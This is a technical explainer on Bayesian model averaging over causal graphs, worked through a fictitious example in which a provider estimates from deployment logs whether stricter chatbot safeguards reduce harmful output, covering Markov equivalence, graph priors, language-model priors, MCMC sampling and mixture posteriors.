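# Bayesian model averaging over causal graphs for estimating the effects of AI safety interventions

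## Causal graphs and the effect of a safety intervention

Bayesian model averaging over causal graphs is a statistical method for estimating the effect of an action when it is uncertain which variables cause which. An analyst specifies several candidate causal graphs, estimates the effect under each, and averages the estimates, giving more weight to graphs that are more probable given the data and prior knowledge. In AI safety, the action is an intervention on a deployed system or its training, such as a stricter filter on a chatbot's answers or an extra round of training meant to make a model refuse dangerous requests. Companies often have to judge these interventions from records of ordinary use, which usually fit more than one causal graph.

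Suppose a company provides a language model to several hundred operators. Each operator runs the model in its own product and decides how strict its safeguard should be. The company has logs from all these deployments and wants to estimate the effect of stricter safeguards on the amount of harmful output.

This situation is common. According to Google's *Safety settings* guide, developers who build on Gemini models choose among four thresholds for each category of harm, from blocking nothing to blocking anything with even a low probability of being unsafe. Providers also judge safety measures by what happens in live traffic. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that an update had cut the responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80% across several areas of mental health. It warned that its figures for how common such conversations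 are might shift as users changed their behaviour.

Comparing harmful output in the logs of deployments with strict and lax safeguards can mislead, because operators had reasons for their settings, and those reasons may also affect harmful output. In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem with routers, programs that send each query to one of several models. If a router sends harder queries to the larger model, that model can look worse in the logs just because its queries were harder. They argue that language model logs typically have this problem because an earlier policy chose what to do in each case, not at random.

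### Structural causal models and interventions

The provider's question concerns a world in which somebody changes the settings, while the logs come from a world in which nobody did. Getting from one to the other takes assumptions about how the logged values arose, and a structural causal model is a way of writing those assumptions down. It has one equation for each variable, which produces the variable from its direct causes and a noise term standing for everything else:

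V = f(direct causes of V, noise)

The equals sign here works like an assignment in a computer program. Changing a variable on the right can change V, but not the other way around.

The causal graph is a picture of these equations. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from A to B if A appears in the equation for B, meaning that A directly affects B. The direct causes of a variable are called its parents, and together they form its parent set. The graph is usually called a directed acyclic graph (DAG) because it has no cycles, so following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than including one. As Maathuis and Nandy (2015) point out in *A review of some recent advances in causal inference*, an arrow from A to B means only that A may be a direct cause of B, whereas omitting the arrow rules this out.

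Maathuis and Nandy also assume that the graph has no cycles, meaning no feedback loops, and that the noise terms are independent, so no unmeasured variable affects two of the measured ones. Either assumption may fail for deployed chatbots. For example, an operator may tighten a safeguard, see users change their habits, and then adjust the safeguard again, which is a feedback loop.

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets X to the value x from outside. In the model, this replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the graph, it removes the arrows into X. Treating the other equations as unchanged is a substantive assumption, and Maathuis and Nandy call equations that satisfy it autonomous. The total effect of X on an outcome Y is the change in the expected value of Y when X is set one unit higher, counting all causal paths from X to Y.

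A confounder is a variable that affects both the intervention variable and the outcome, and a mediator is a variable through which the intervention affects the outcome. A hypothetical example from the same review contains both. Of 1,500 prisoners, 500 take part in a rehabilitation programme. Within two years of release, the police rearrest 20% of the participants and 50% of the others. In Maathuis and Nandy's graph, a prisoner's motivation is a confounder because it affects both participation and rearrest. Social skills are a mediator because the programme teaches them and they in turn affect rearrest.

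The 20% is the rearrest rate among prisoners who chose to join. In symbols it is an instance of E[Y | X = x], the expected outcome among those in whom X happens to equal x. A prison service that thinks of making the programme compulsory needs E[Y | do(X = x)], the expected outcome if it set X to x for everybody. Suppose that X has a single parent M and that Y is not a parent of X. Then the two quantities are

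E[Y | X = x] = Σₘ E[Y | X = x, M = m] · P(M = m | X = x)

E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σₘ E[Y | X = x, M = m] · P(M = m)

The two sums have the same first factor and differ only in their weights. Motivated prisoners are overrepresented among the volunteers, so the first sum gives them extra weight, while a compulsory programme would take in motivated and unmotivated prisoners in proportion to their numbers. If X has no parents, the observed average equals the causal one. The two are also equal if a roll of a die decides who takes part, which is the appeal of randomised experiments such as those that Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran on AI agents in *Knowing When to Intervene*.

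### Two rules for linear models

Computing the sums above requires an estimate of the expected outcome at every combination of x and m. The linear-Gaussian model is a common way to make this manageable. It treats each variable as a weighted sum of its direct causes plus normal noise, so each arrow has a single coefficient. Pearl (2013), in *Linear Models*, explains the benefits and limitations of this simplification. In this model, the effect of raising a variable by one unit does not depend on the level of any other variable, so every deployment responds to an intervention in the same way.

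Given linearity, there are two ways to find a total effect. One is to trace paths. The effect that travels along a directed path from X to Y is the product of the coefficients on its arrows, and the total effect is the sum of these products over all such paths. An example from Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann (2009), in *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data*, shows the rule at work (the letters are changed here). A variable A affects B and C with a coefficient of 0.8 each, and the outcome is

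Y = 2A − B − C + noise

Raising A by one unit adds 2 to Y directly and subtracts 0.8 through each of B and C, for a total effect of 0.4. This is the smallest total effect of the three in magnitude, since the totals for B and C are both −1. Somebody who regressed Y on all three variables might still conclude that A is the one to act on, because its coefficient would be 2 and the others would be −1. The coefficient of 2 correctly measures A's direct effect, with B and C held fixed, but setting A in practice also changes B and C.

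The other rule needs only one regression and only a small part of the graph. Regress Y on X together with the parents of X, and the coefficient on X is the total effect. If Y is itself a parent of X, the total effect is zero and no regression is necessary. This is the parent-adjustment rule, and the reason it works is short enough to give. When all the variables are jointly normal, the expected outcome given X and its parents is a linear function,

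E[Y | X = x, parents = p] = a + b·x + c·p

Intervening on X does not change the distribution of its parents, because the arrows run from the parents to X. Averaging over that distribution therefore turns c·p into a constant, leaving a straight line in x whose slope is the regression coefficient b. In the example with A, B and C, A has no parents, so regressing Y on A alone gives A's total effect, a slope of 0.4.

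If an arrow runs from Y to X, the effect of X on Y is zero, because the graph cannot contain cycles and so no directed path can lead from X to Y. *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (Kaptein, 2025) gives an example from public policy, in which people who take part in job training find work more often. If that is because people with good job prospects sign up, expanding the programme would not raise employment, however strong the correlation. The same could be true of safeguards if operators tighten them only after discovering harmful outputs.

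Adjusting for an additional variable can make an estimate worse if that variable is a mediator. Pearl gives an example in which X affects Y only through Z, so the total effect is the product of two coefficients. If the analyst adjusts for Z, the coefficient on X falls to zero, and an effective intervention appears to have no effect. Whether the analyst must include or leave out a variable therefore depends on the graph.

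### The safeguard example

The following example is fictitious, numbers included, and it will serve for the rest of the discussion. A provider has logs from 400 deployments and three variables for each:

- X, the strictness of the safeguard
- M, the share of requests that are risky
- Y, the rate of harmful output

All three variables are standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so effects are in standard deviations. The correlation is 0.6 between X and M, 0.5 between M and Y, and 0.1 between X and Y. The last correlation means that stricter deployments have slightly more harmful output.

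The provider entertains two causal graphs. In both of them X and M affect Y. They differ in the direction of one arrow.

In graph 1 the arrow runs from M to X because operators tighten safeguards where traffic is risky, so M is a confounder. For example, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page describes how the company could reroute requests from its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2 when automated systems flagged them as risky cybersecurity work. These checks at first applied to whole accounts. The direction of the arrow does not determine the sign of the coefficient. Google's guide describes a developer of video game dialogue who may decide to let through more content that the filter rates as dangerous. The arrow would still run from M to X, but riskier-looking traffic would lead to a laxer setting.

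In graph 2 the arrow runs from X to M, so strict safeguards change what users ask and M is a mediator. Refusals do seem to change what users do. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) found that a refusal lowered later re-engagement by 3 to 17 percentage points for about half of the models that could be measured precisely. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), an interview study of people who turn to chatbots for mental health support, describes users who switched to another chatbot or gave up after a refusal. However, graph 2 fits the positive correlation of 0.6 only if strictness *raises* the share of risky requests. That could happen if strict safeguards refuse harmless requests by mistake and drive ordinary users away while determined users rephrase and try again. Kireyev traced an odd result in one deployment to persistent users who retried what the model had refused, but this is weak evidence that strictness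 raises the share. The share would fall if the users who leave are mainly those with risky requests.

Now for the estimates. Under graph 1 the parent set of X is {M}, so the analyst regresses Y on X and M. With standardised variables the coefficient on X follows from the three correlations, by a formula that Pearl gives:

(r_XY − r_MY · r_XM) / (1 − r_XM²) = (0.1 − 0.5 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.36) = (0.1 − 0.3) / 0.64 = −0.31

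The numerator is the raw correlation minus the part expected merely because strict deployments have riskier traffic. The denominator is the share of the variation in strictness that M does not account for. Under graph 1, making the safeguard one standard deviation stricter therefore lowers harmful output by about 0.31 standard deviations.

In graph 2, no other variable affects X, so its parent set is empty. The analyst therefore regresses Y on X alone, and because the variables are standardised, the slope equals their correlation, +0.10. Under this graph, setting the safeguard one standard deviation stricter raises harmful output by a tenth of a standard deviation.

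The standard errors come from the usual regression formulas. For graph 1, X and M together explain 31.25% of the variance of Y, so the standard error is the square root of 0.6875 / (397 × 0.64), or 0.052. For graph 2, it is the square root of 0.99 / 398, or 0.050.

| | Graph 1 | Graph 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow between X and M | M → X | X → M |
| Role of M | Confounder | Mediator |
| Parent set of X | {M} | Empty |
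| Regression | Y on X and M | Y on X |
| Total effect of X on Y | −0.31 | +0.10 |
| Standard error | 0.052 | 0.050 |
| 95% interval | −0.41 to −0.21 | 0.00 to 0.20 |

The lower end of the interval for graph 2 is just above zero, so an analyst who trusted that graph could report a statistically significant harm. An analyst who trusted graph 1 could use the same 400 rows to report a highly significant benefit. Suppose that one standard deviation of Y is two harmful responses per thousand. The analyst who trusted graph 2 would then estimate that the stricter safeguard adds 0.2 harmful responses per thousand, while the analyst who trusted graph 1 would estimate that it removes about 0.6.

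Path tracing shows where the disagreement sits. In both graphs the parents of Y are X and M, so in both graphs the regression of Y on X and M supplies the coefficients on the arrows into Y. These are −0.3125 for X and 0.6875 for M. The arrow between X and M has a coefficient of 0.6 whichever way it points. Multiplying along the route through M gives 0.6 × 0.6875 = 0.4125, and adding the direct coefficient recovers the observed correlation:

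−0.3125 + 0.4125 = 0.10

The two graphs thus have the same coefficients, but they differ in whether the effect of the safeguard includes the 0.4125. Under graph 2 it does, because a stricter safeguard brings riskier traffic, which more than cancels the direct benefit. Under graph 1 it does not, because riskier traffic led to the stricter safeguards, and imposing stricter safeguards would not change the traffic.

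E[Y | X = x] equals 0.10x under both graphs, but E[Y | do(X = x)] equals −0.31x under graph 1 and 0.10x under graph 2. More logs would not reduce the difference between these two effects. With 40,000 deployments and the same correlations, the standard errors would shrink by a factor of ten, to about 0.005, but the two estimates would be as far apart as before.

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, in which an association changes sign once a third variable is taken into account. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson’s Paradox*, recounts how Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick showed in 1981 that the same numbers can justify opposite decisions. The separate tables for men and women gave the right answer when the third variable was a patient's gender, which no treatment changes, but the combined table gave the right answer when it was the height of a plant, which the treatment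 did affect. Pearl argues that the choice of table depends on the causal graph, and he notes that a graph with a confounder and a graph with a mediator can each generate any distribution that the other can. The two graphs for the safeguard are such a pair (they are Markov equivalent), and the provider's correlations fit both perfectly.

Graph selection would choose one of the two graphs and report only its estimate, −0.31 or +0.10 with a standard error near 0.05, as if the other graph were known to be false. Bayesian model averaging would weight each estimate by the posterior probability of its graph, so doubt about the arrow between X and M would increase the stated uncertainty about the effect. *Bayesian Model Averaging for Causality Estimation and its Approximation* (2021) applies this method to linear models of this kind.

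## How data and prior knowledge weigh the candidate graphs

Bayesian model averaging needs a probability for each candidate graph. Bayes' rule gives it up to a constant:

P(G | D) ∝ P(D | G) · P(G)

D is the data, such as the provider's 400 logged deployments. The prior, P(G), is the probability the analyst gives graph G before looking at the data. The marginal likelihood, P(D | G), measures how well the graph predicts the data. Multiplying the two for each graph and dividing by the sum of these products over all candidates gives the graph posterior, a set of probabilities that add up to one.

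A graph alone predicts little, because its arrows have no coefficients yet. Kuipers and Moffa (2015), in *Partition MCMC for Inference on Acyclic Digraphs*, define the marginal likelihood as an average over the possible values:

P(D | G) = ∫ P(D | G, θ) · P(θ | G) dθ

θ stands for the coefficients and noise variances, and P(θ | G) is their prior. This average penalises needless arrows without any explicit rule against them. An extra arrow can never worsen the best fit, but it brings in many new coefficient values that fit badly, and these pull the average down.

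Under the Bayesian information criterion, a standard large-sample approximation, the penalty for each additional coefficient is to divide the marginal likelihood by about √n, which is 20 for 400 deployments. Suppose the provider deletes the arrow from X (strictness) to Y (harmful output). The graph then implies that X and Y are uncorrelated among deployments with equally risky traffic (M), but their correlation among such deployments in the logs is −0.29. Restoring the arrow multiplies the maximized likelihood by about 36 million, so after the penalty of 20, the graph with the arrow is favored by 1.8 million to one. If the correlation had been exactly zero, restoring the arrow would not have raised the likelihood, and the graph without it would be favored by 20 to one.

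### Graphs that no amount of logs can separate

The data are far less helpful about the direction of arrows. Take three variables and let arrows join A to B and B to C, but not A to C. There are three kinds of graph:

- In a chain, A → B → C, A and C are correlated, but they become independent once B is known.
- In a fork, A ← B → C, exactly the same is true.
- In a collider, A → B ← C, A and C are independent, and they become dependent once B is known.

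Data can therefore distinguish the collider from the other two graphs, but the chain and the fork are Markov equivalent, meaning they imply the same conditional independences. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) uses this example to show that Markov equivalent graphs can imply different causal effects. The total effect of A on C is the product of the two coefficients in the chain, but zero in the fork and in the reversed chain from C to A.

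Larger graphs can be checked for equivalence quickly, because two graphs are equivalent if and only if they join the same pairs of variables and contain the same immoralities (Radhakrishnan, Solus and Uhler, 2017, *Counting Markov Equivalence Classes for DAG models on Trees*). An immorality is a pair of arrows that point to the same variable from two causes that no arrow joins.

The provider's two graphs pass. Both join all three pairs. In both, arrows from X and M meet at Y, but an arrow also joins X and M, so neither graph contains an immorality. The equivalence is also visible in how each graph builds up the joint distribution:

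Graph 1: P(M) · P(X | M) · P(Y | X, M)

Graph 2: P(X) · P(M | X) · P(Y | X, M)

The first two factors multiply to P(X, M) in either case, which is why both graphs fit the logs equally well. If the score gives equivalent graphs the same marginal likelihood, then

P(G₁ | D) / P(G₂ | D) = 1 × P(G₁) / P(G₂)

A provider that initially assigns 70% probability to graph 1 and 30% to graph 2 will assign the same probabilities after 400 logs or 40,000.

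The factor of 1 in this equation depends on the coefficient priors. Ni warns that choosing these priors separately for each graph can give equivalent graphs different marginal likelihoods, because each integral then weights the same distributions differently. Software would report this as a preference for one direction, although it comes from the parameterisation and not from evidence. Geiger and Heckerman worked out compatible priors in 2002. *Towards Scalable Bayesian Learning of Causal DAGs* (Viinikka, Pensar and colleagues, 2020) uses the BGe score for linear-Gaussian models, which builds on such priors and gives equivalent graphs equal marginal likelihoods.

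### What can break the tie

The correlations cannot distinguish M → X from X → M, so the analyst needs other information, the simplest being time order. If every operator fixed the setting before the first request arrived, the traffic cannot have caused the setting, which rules out graph 1 as drawn. But this does not establish graph 2, because an operator who expects risky users may choose a strict setting in advance. The kind of audience is then a hidden common cause of X and M, and regressing Y on X and M still gives the right effect, −0.31, as under graph 1. Time order is enough to establish graph 2 only if the analyst can also rule out such anticipation and knows that nobody changed the setting later.

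The shape of the noise can also show which way an edge points. Suppose that X = M + noise, where M and the noise are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the analyst regresses X on M, the residual is the noise, which has the same distribution whatever M is. If the analyst instead regresses M on X, the slope is ½ and the residual is M − X/2. This residual is always 0 when X is −2 or 2, but it is +1 or −1 when X is 0. It depends on X even though it is uncorrelated with X, so this direction is wrong. This method can't identify the direction if M and the noise are both normal, because the residual is then independent of the regressor in both directions.

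The linear non-Gaussian acyclic model (LiNGAM) of Shimizu and colleagues uses this asymmetry to recover the whole graph. It assumes linear equations, independent non-normal noise terms and no hidden common cause. Ni adds that noise close to normal carries little information about direction in a finite sample. The share of risky requests lies between 0 and 1 and is unlikely to be exactly normal, so the data may help the provider determine causal direction. However, the same bounds make the assumption of linear equations doubtful.

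Curvature can also help identify the causal direction. If X = f(M) + noise, with a nonlinear f and noise independent of M, there is usually no function g for which M = g(X) + independent noise. These nonlinear additive-noise models assume that the noise has the same spread at every level of M. Some mechanisms still fit in both directions, including a straight line with normal noise. A badly fitted curve also leaves residuals that depend on the predictor, even in the correct direction. *Bayesian Causal Inference with Gaussian Process Networks* (Giudice, Kuipers and Moffa, 2024) combines flexible curves with a posterior over graphs, but this makes the marginal likelihoods much harder to compute.

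If all noise terms have the same variance, the data can reveal causal direction even when the equations are linear and the noise is normal. A variable without causes varies only through its own noise, while every other variable also varies with its causes, so the variable with the smallest variance comes first in the causal order. This comparison depends on the units of measurement. The provider standardised its three variables, which set every variance to 1 and removed the information about direction. Even in the original units, there is no obvious reason for a strictness setting and a share of requests to have equally variable noise.

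Interventional data can distinguish graph 1 from graph 2 without any assumption about the shape or size of the noise. If the provider sets strictness at random in some deployments, the correlation between strictness and risky traffic in those deployments will disappear under graph 1 and persist under graph 2. The provider must still know which variable it changed and assume that the other equations stayed the same.

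Each of these routes changes the likelihood except time order, which rules graphs out. A linear-Gaussian score applied to the original logs ignores skewed noise and curvature, so it ties graphs even where the data could distinguish them.

### What the candidate set takes for granted

The posterior assigns probability only to graphs the analyst has included. Four assumptions usually define this set, and someone who knows how a product runs can question each of them.

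| Assumption | What it means | What to ask about the deployments |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden common cause | Anything that affects two logged variables is itself in the logs | Did something unlogged, such as the skill of an operator's engineers, affect both the setting and the harm? |
| No cycles | No variable affects itself by way of others | Did operators change the setting in response to traffic that the setting had already altered? |
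| Markov condition | Once a variable's direct causes are known, only its own effects help to predict it further | At equal strictness and equally risky traffic, does another logged variable that harm does not affect still predict harm? |
| Faithfulness | Effects along different paths never cancel exactly | Did operators tune the setting until the rate of harm stayed level? |

Kuipers and Moffa describe the conditions for reading a graph causally, such as the absence of hidden confounders, as strict and quite likely untestable. In an example of Ni's, a hidden variable affects the first two variables in a chain. The independence typical of a chain still holds, so the data give no sign of the hidden variable, but the regression coefficient between those two variables no longer equals the effect of the first on the second.

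Safeguards seem especially likely to violate faithfulness, at least approximately. In the running example, the direct effect and the association through M nearly cancel, so the correlation between strictness and harm is only 0.10. An operator who tightens the safeguard until harm returns to a tolerable level produces this kind of cancellation on purpose, much as a thermostat hides the relation between heating and room temperature.

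With 400 logs, the near-cancellation is enough to favor the collider X → M ← Y over graphs 1 and 2. The collider has no arrow between X and Y and implies that their correlation is zero. Because the correlation of 0.10 is so close to zero, leaving out the arrow reduces the fit by a factor of only 7.5 and avoids the penalty of 20. By the same approximation as before, the collider's marginal likelihood is therefore 2.7 times that of graph 1 or graph 2, even though strictness has no effect on harm under the collider. More data would distinguish the collider from graphs 1 and 2, but not those two from each other. With 40,000 deployments and the same correlations, the collider's marginal likelihood would be lower than theirs by a factor of more than 10⁸⁰.

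### The prior as a premise

Until then, the results depend a good deal on the prior. Three variables allow 25 graphs, which fall into 11 equivalence classes. The six graphs that join all three pairs form one class, and the collider X → M ← Y is a class by itself. Given the provider's logs, these seven graphs have nearly all of the posterior probability. An analyst with no view on which graph is right might give every graph the same prior probability, or give every class the same probability and divide it equally among its graphs. Viinikka and colleagues use a third rule, in which a graph's prior probability depends on how many parents each variable has but not on which variables those parents are.

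| Prior | Six fully connected graphs | Collider X → M ← Y |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over graphs | 69% | 31% |
| Viinikka and colleagues | 53% | 47% |
| Uniform over classes | 27% | 73% |

All three rows use the same 400 logs, and any of the priors could be considered neutral. The two uniform priors still differ when there are more variables. In *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models* (2013), Gillispie and Perlman counted the classes for up to ten variables and found that the ratio of classes to graphs appears to level off at about 0.267. Classes with a single member were the most common. A prior that is uniform over classes therefore favours graphs whose arrows the data can orient completely, although there is no obvious reason to think those graphs are more likely to be true.

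Knowledge of the product can be more informative than either uniform prior. Suppose the provider is sure that harmful output does not affect strictness or traffic, so that no arrow leaves Y. This rules out 13 of the 25 graphs, including the collider and four of the six fully connected graphs. Graph 1 and graph 2 remain, each with a posterior probability of one half under any of the three priors, and all other graphs together have a probability of less than one in a million. This exclusion justifies considering only two graphs. It would be wrong if users who receive a harmful answer return for more, or if operators react to incidents. Such an error is serious because no data can raise a graph's probability from zero.

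### Language models as a source of priors

When no expert is available, some researchers ask a language model which variables cause which. Verma, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) first tested such answers on their own in *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors*. They asked GPT-4o about one pair of variables at a time on Asia, a benchmark with eight variables. It found every true arrow, but more than half of the arrows it proposed were false.

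The method treats each answer from the language model as a noisy sample. Data arrive in batches, and for each batch an ordinary discovery algorithm proposes a graph in which some arrows may not yet have a direction. The method then asks the language model about the pairs of variables where an answer is expected to be most useful, and tallies the answers for each pair. When one answer has come up often enough, it becomes background knowledge that constrains the graph for the next batch. Bayes' rule motivates the design, but the method tracks beliefs about individual arrows and never computes a posterior over whole graphs.

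On Asia, this gave an F1 score (which combines the share of proposed arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows that are found) of 0.67, compared with 0.40 for the best competitor. On Alarm, which has 37 variables, the score was only 0.29, and an algorithm that used only the data made fewer total errors. Two other datasets, on website users, have no known causal graph. Verma and colleagues scored those results against the output of another discovery algorithm, so the scores measure agreement between algorithms.

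Verma and colleagues also report that the answers became more consistent from batch to batch. On one of the website datasets, a measure of disagreement among the answers fell from 0.48 to 0.09 over seven batches. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because the later prompts contained the graph built partly from earlier answers. They advise checking the graphs with domain experts or interventional studies before acting on them.

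Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, give the language model's answers a larger role. Their method, Agentic Causal Bayesian Optimization, starts with a language model proposing up to eight candidate graphs, which are given equal probabilities. A separate program then looks for the question whose answer would best distinguish the candidates. Each question has the form "Does this variable change if somebody sets that one?" The language model answers three times, and the program uses the majority answer. It multiplies the probability of each graph that implies this answer by 0.9 and the probability of every other graph by 0.1, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The process repeats for up to 20 rounds.

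They tested this on Corr2Cause, a set of puzzles that state which of several variables are correlated or independent and ask whether a causal claim follows. The F1 score of the model GLM-5.1 rose from 34.2 to 93.2, a large gain in deduction from stated premises. A smaller model trained on such puzzles scored 92.0. An extended test with up to 24 variables is harder to interpret because the correct answer was always "no", so a program that gave only that answer would have scored 100%.

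To apply the procedure to the safeguard, we can ask whether the share of risky requests would change if the provider set the strictness. The answer is "yes" under graph 2 and "no" under graph 1. A single "yes" moves the probabilities from 50–50 to 90–10 in favour of graph 2, and a second would move them to almost 99–1 if the program counted it as independent. The probabilities shift this much even though nobody has changed the strictness to test the answer.

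Roy and Parbhoo argue that a language model's answers about interventions have the same logical content as a physical experiment, provided that the model is right more than half the time. But an experiment's result depends on how these deployments work, whereas a language model's answer depends on its training and the prompt, and would be the same whichever graph was true of this provider. Repeating the question helps little, because an error from the training data will come up again. In the lettered puzzles, the model has only the listed correlations, which cannot separate a chain from a fork. (One passage of the paper mistakenly denies that these two are Markov equivalent.) The model's answers may be well-informed opinions about interventions. They belong in the prior P(G), weighted by how often the model has been right about similar systems, and not in P(D | G).

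### Sampling graphs when there are too many to list

With three variables, a computer can score every graph. There are 543 graphs on four variables, 29,281 on five and about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ on ten. Scoring all the ten-variable graphs at a million per second would take around 130,000 years. *Computing Posterior Probabilities of Structural Features in Bayesian Networks* (2012) puts the practical limit for summing over all graphs below eight variables.

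Larger problems call for a sample of graphs, drawn so that each graph appears in proportion to its posterior probability. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) produces such a sample by a random walk. The oldest version, structure MCMC, works as follows:

1. Start from any graph without cycles.
2. Propose a neighbouring graph by adding, deleting or reversing one arrow, and reject it if it contains a cycle.
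3. Divide the proposed graph's P(D | G) · P(G) by that of the current graph, and correct for the number of neighbours each graph has. Move if the ratio is at least one. Otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio.
4. Record the current graph and go back to step 2.

The sum over all graphs cancels in the ratio in step 3, so the program does not need to compute it. After a long enough walk, the share of records that show a given graph approximates its posterior probability. The usual scores are products with one factor for each variable and its parents, so when an arrow is added, the program recomputes only one factor. The walk can have trouble when good graphs differ in many arrows and only bad graphs lie between them. Kuipers and Moffa saw severe difficulties with as few as 14 variables.

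In *Being Bayesian about Network Structure* (2013), Friedman and Koller let the walk move through orders of the variables instead. In a given order, each variable may have parents only among those before it, so no cycle can arise and the parents of each variable can be chosen separately. This makes it cheap to add up the scores of all graphs that fit the order:

score(order) = ∏ᵢ Σ S(Xᵢ, parents of Xᵢ)

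S is the factor for one variable, and the sum runs over all parent sets that the order allows. The walk proposes a new order, for example by swapping two variables, and accepts or rejects it by the ratio of these scores. For each order visited, the program draws a graph by choosing each variable's parents with probability proportional to their scores. There are far fewer orders than graphs, and a walk over orders gets stuck less often than a walk over graphs, though Niinimäki, Parviainen and Koivisto note in *Partial Order MCMC for Structure Discovery in Bayesian Networks* (2012) that it can still be trapped.

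Order MCMC gives extra weight to graphs that fit more than one order of the variables, and this bias matters for causal questions. Three variables have six orders, and each order allows eight graphs. That makes 48 combinations but only 25 distinct graphs, so the method counts some graphs more than once. The chain X → M → Y fits one order. The fork X ← M → Y fits two, because X and Y can follow M in either order. The fork therefore gets twice the weight of the chain, although both fit the data equally well and only the chain gives X an effect on Y. *Bayesian structure learning and sampling of Bayesian networks with the R package BiDAG* (2021) suggests that the bias may not matter much in practice, since averages over such samples came very close to the true structures in simulations. This is less reassuring for effects, which can depend on a single arrow, as in the safeguard example.

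Partition MCMC, which Kuipers and Moffa introduced, removes the bias by sorting the variables into layers. The first layer contains the variables without parents. The second contains those that have no parents once the first layer and its arrows are removed, and so on. Every graph has exactly one such arrangement, so the method counts no graph twice.

*Efficient Sampling and Structure Learning of Bayesian Networks* (2018) gives an example with five variables, in which variables 1 and 5 form the first layer, 3 and 4 the second, and 2 the third. Each variable after the first layer needs at least one parent in the layer just before its own, or it would belong to an earlier layer. Variables 3 and 4 can each have 1, 5 or both as parents, so each has three options. Variable 2 has 12 options, because it can take parents from the second layer in three ways and from the first in four, including taking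 none. The arrangement therefore covers 12 × 3 × 3 = 108 graphs, and the program scores them all at once.

The walk then splits a layer, merges two neighbouring layers or moves variables between layers, and accepts or rejects the result based on the ratio of the new total score to the old one. From each recorded arrangement the program draws one graph, again choosing parents with probability proportional to their scores. The program then averages the effects over these graphs.

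This method converges more slowly than sampling orders and needs a larger table of scores. Viinikka and colleagues reduce the computation in their program Gadget by giving each variable a short list of candidate parents, 15 for instance, and computing the necessary sums in advance. They also run 16 linked walks in parallel, most of them on a flattened version of the posterior, which makes it easier to leave a local peak. Gadget allows any set of up to three parents, but a larger set must come entirely from the variable's list, so graphs that break this rule never appear in the sample.

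## How effects are averaged over graphs

A set of weighted graphs is only half of what the provider needs. Each graph also implies an effect, and Bayesian model averaging combines the two:

p(τ | D) = Σ_G p(τ | G, D) · P(G | D)

Here τ is the total effect of X on Y, and P(G | D) is the graph posterior. The other factor, p(τ | G, D), is the posterior distribution of the effect if G is the true graph. In a linear-Gaussian model with a few hundred observations, this distribution is approximately normal, with the regression estimate as its mean and the standard error as its standard deviation. A graph with no directed path from X to Y contributes a spike at exactly zero.

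The averaged posterior is a mixture of the effect distributions from each graph. To draw one value from it, a program picks a graph with probability P(G | D) and then draws an effect from that graph's distribution. Many such draws approximate the averaged posterior.

### Variance within and between graphs

Write w_G for the weight P(G | D), μ_G for the mean effect under graph G and σ_G² for its variance. The averaged mean is μ = Σ w_G μ_G. The expected square of any quantity is its variance plus its squared mean, so

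E[τ² | D] = Σ w_G (σ_G² + μ_G²)

Subtracting μ² gives the variance. Since Σ w_G μ_G² − μ² equals Σ w_G (μ_G − μ)², the result is

Var(τ | D) = Σ w_G σ_G² + Σ w_G (μ_G − μ)²

The first sum is the average variance within graphs, which is the uncertainty that would remain on average if we learned the true graph. The second is the variance of the mean effect between graphs. Graph selection gives one graph a weight of 1, which makes the second sum zero.

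As the sample size n grows, the within-graph variance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. The between-graph variance shrinks only if the added data shift weight towards graphs that imply similar effects, and they cannot shift weight among Markov equivalent graphs.

### The averaged effect of the safeguard

The provider has ruled out arrows from Y, which leaves graph 1 (risky traffic is a confounder) and graph 2 (it is a mediator) with a probability of one half each. The calculation is

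Mean: ½ × (−0.3125) + ½ × 0.10 = −0.106

Variance within graphs: ½ × 0.052² + ½ × 0.050² = 0.0026

Variance between graphs: ½ × (−0.206)² + ½ × 0.206² = 0.0425

The total variance is 0.0451, so the standard deviation is 0.212, about four times the 0.05 that either graph gives alone. The disagreement between the graphs accounts for 94% of the variance. With 40,000 deployments and the same correlations, the standard deviation would fall only to 0.206.

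A central 95% interval leaves 2.5% of the probability on each side. Almost all of the lower tail comes from graph 1, which has half the weight, so the lower limit cuts off 5% of that graph's distribution, at −0.3125 − 1.645 × 0.052 = −0.40. The upper limit cuts off 5% of graph 2's distribution, at 0.10 + 1.645 × 0.050 = 0.18. The usual shortcut of taking 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the mean would give −0.52 to 0.31, which is too wide because the mixture is far from normal.

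The mixture has two peaks, near −0.31 and 0.10. Its mean lies between them, where the density is less than a thousandth of that at either peak, and the probability that the effect is within 0.05 of the mean is about 0.1%. The mean corresponds to 0.2 fewer harmful responses per thousand, whereas graph 1 implies 0.6 fewer and graph 2 implies 0.2 more.

The analysis supports either a sizeable benefit or a slight harm, each measured fairly precisely. A provider that reported only "−0.11, standard deviation 0.21" would instead describe a small benefit, measured imprecisely. Reporting the central interval would not be much better, since over a third of it is the gap between −0.21 and 0.00, which holds about 2% of the probability. The provider should publish the whole distribution, or at least the two intervals from the earlier table (−0.41 to −0.21 and 0.00 to 0.20) with a weight of one half on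 each.

The weights themselves come from the prior, and it is easy to see how much depends on them:

| Weight of graph 1 | Mean | Standard deviation | Central 95% interval | Probability that strictness reduces harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.11 | 0.21 | −0.40 to 0.18 | 51% |
| 70% | −0.19 | 0.20 | −0.41 to 0.17 | 71% |
| 90% | −0.27 | 0.13 | −0.41 to 0.13 | 90% |
| 98% | −0.30 | 0.08 | −0.41 to −0.18 | 98% |

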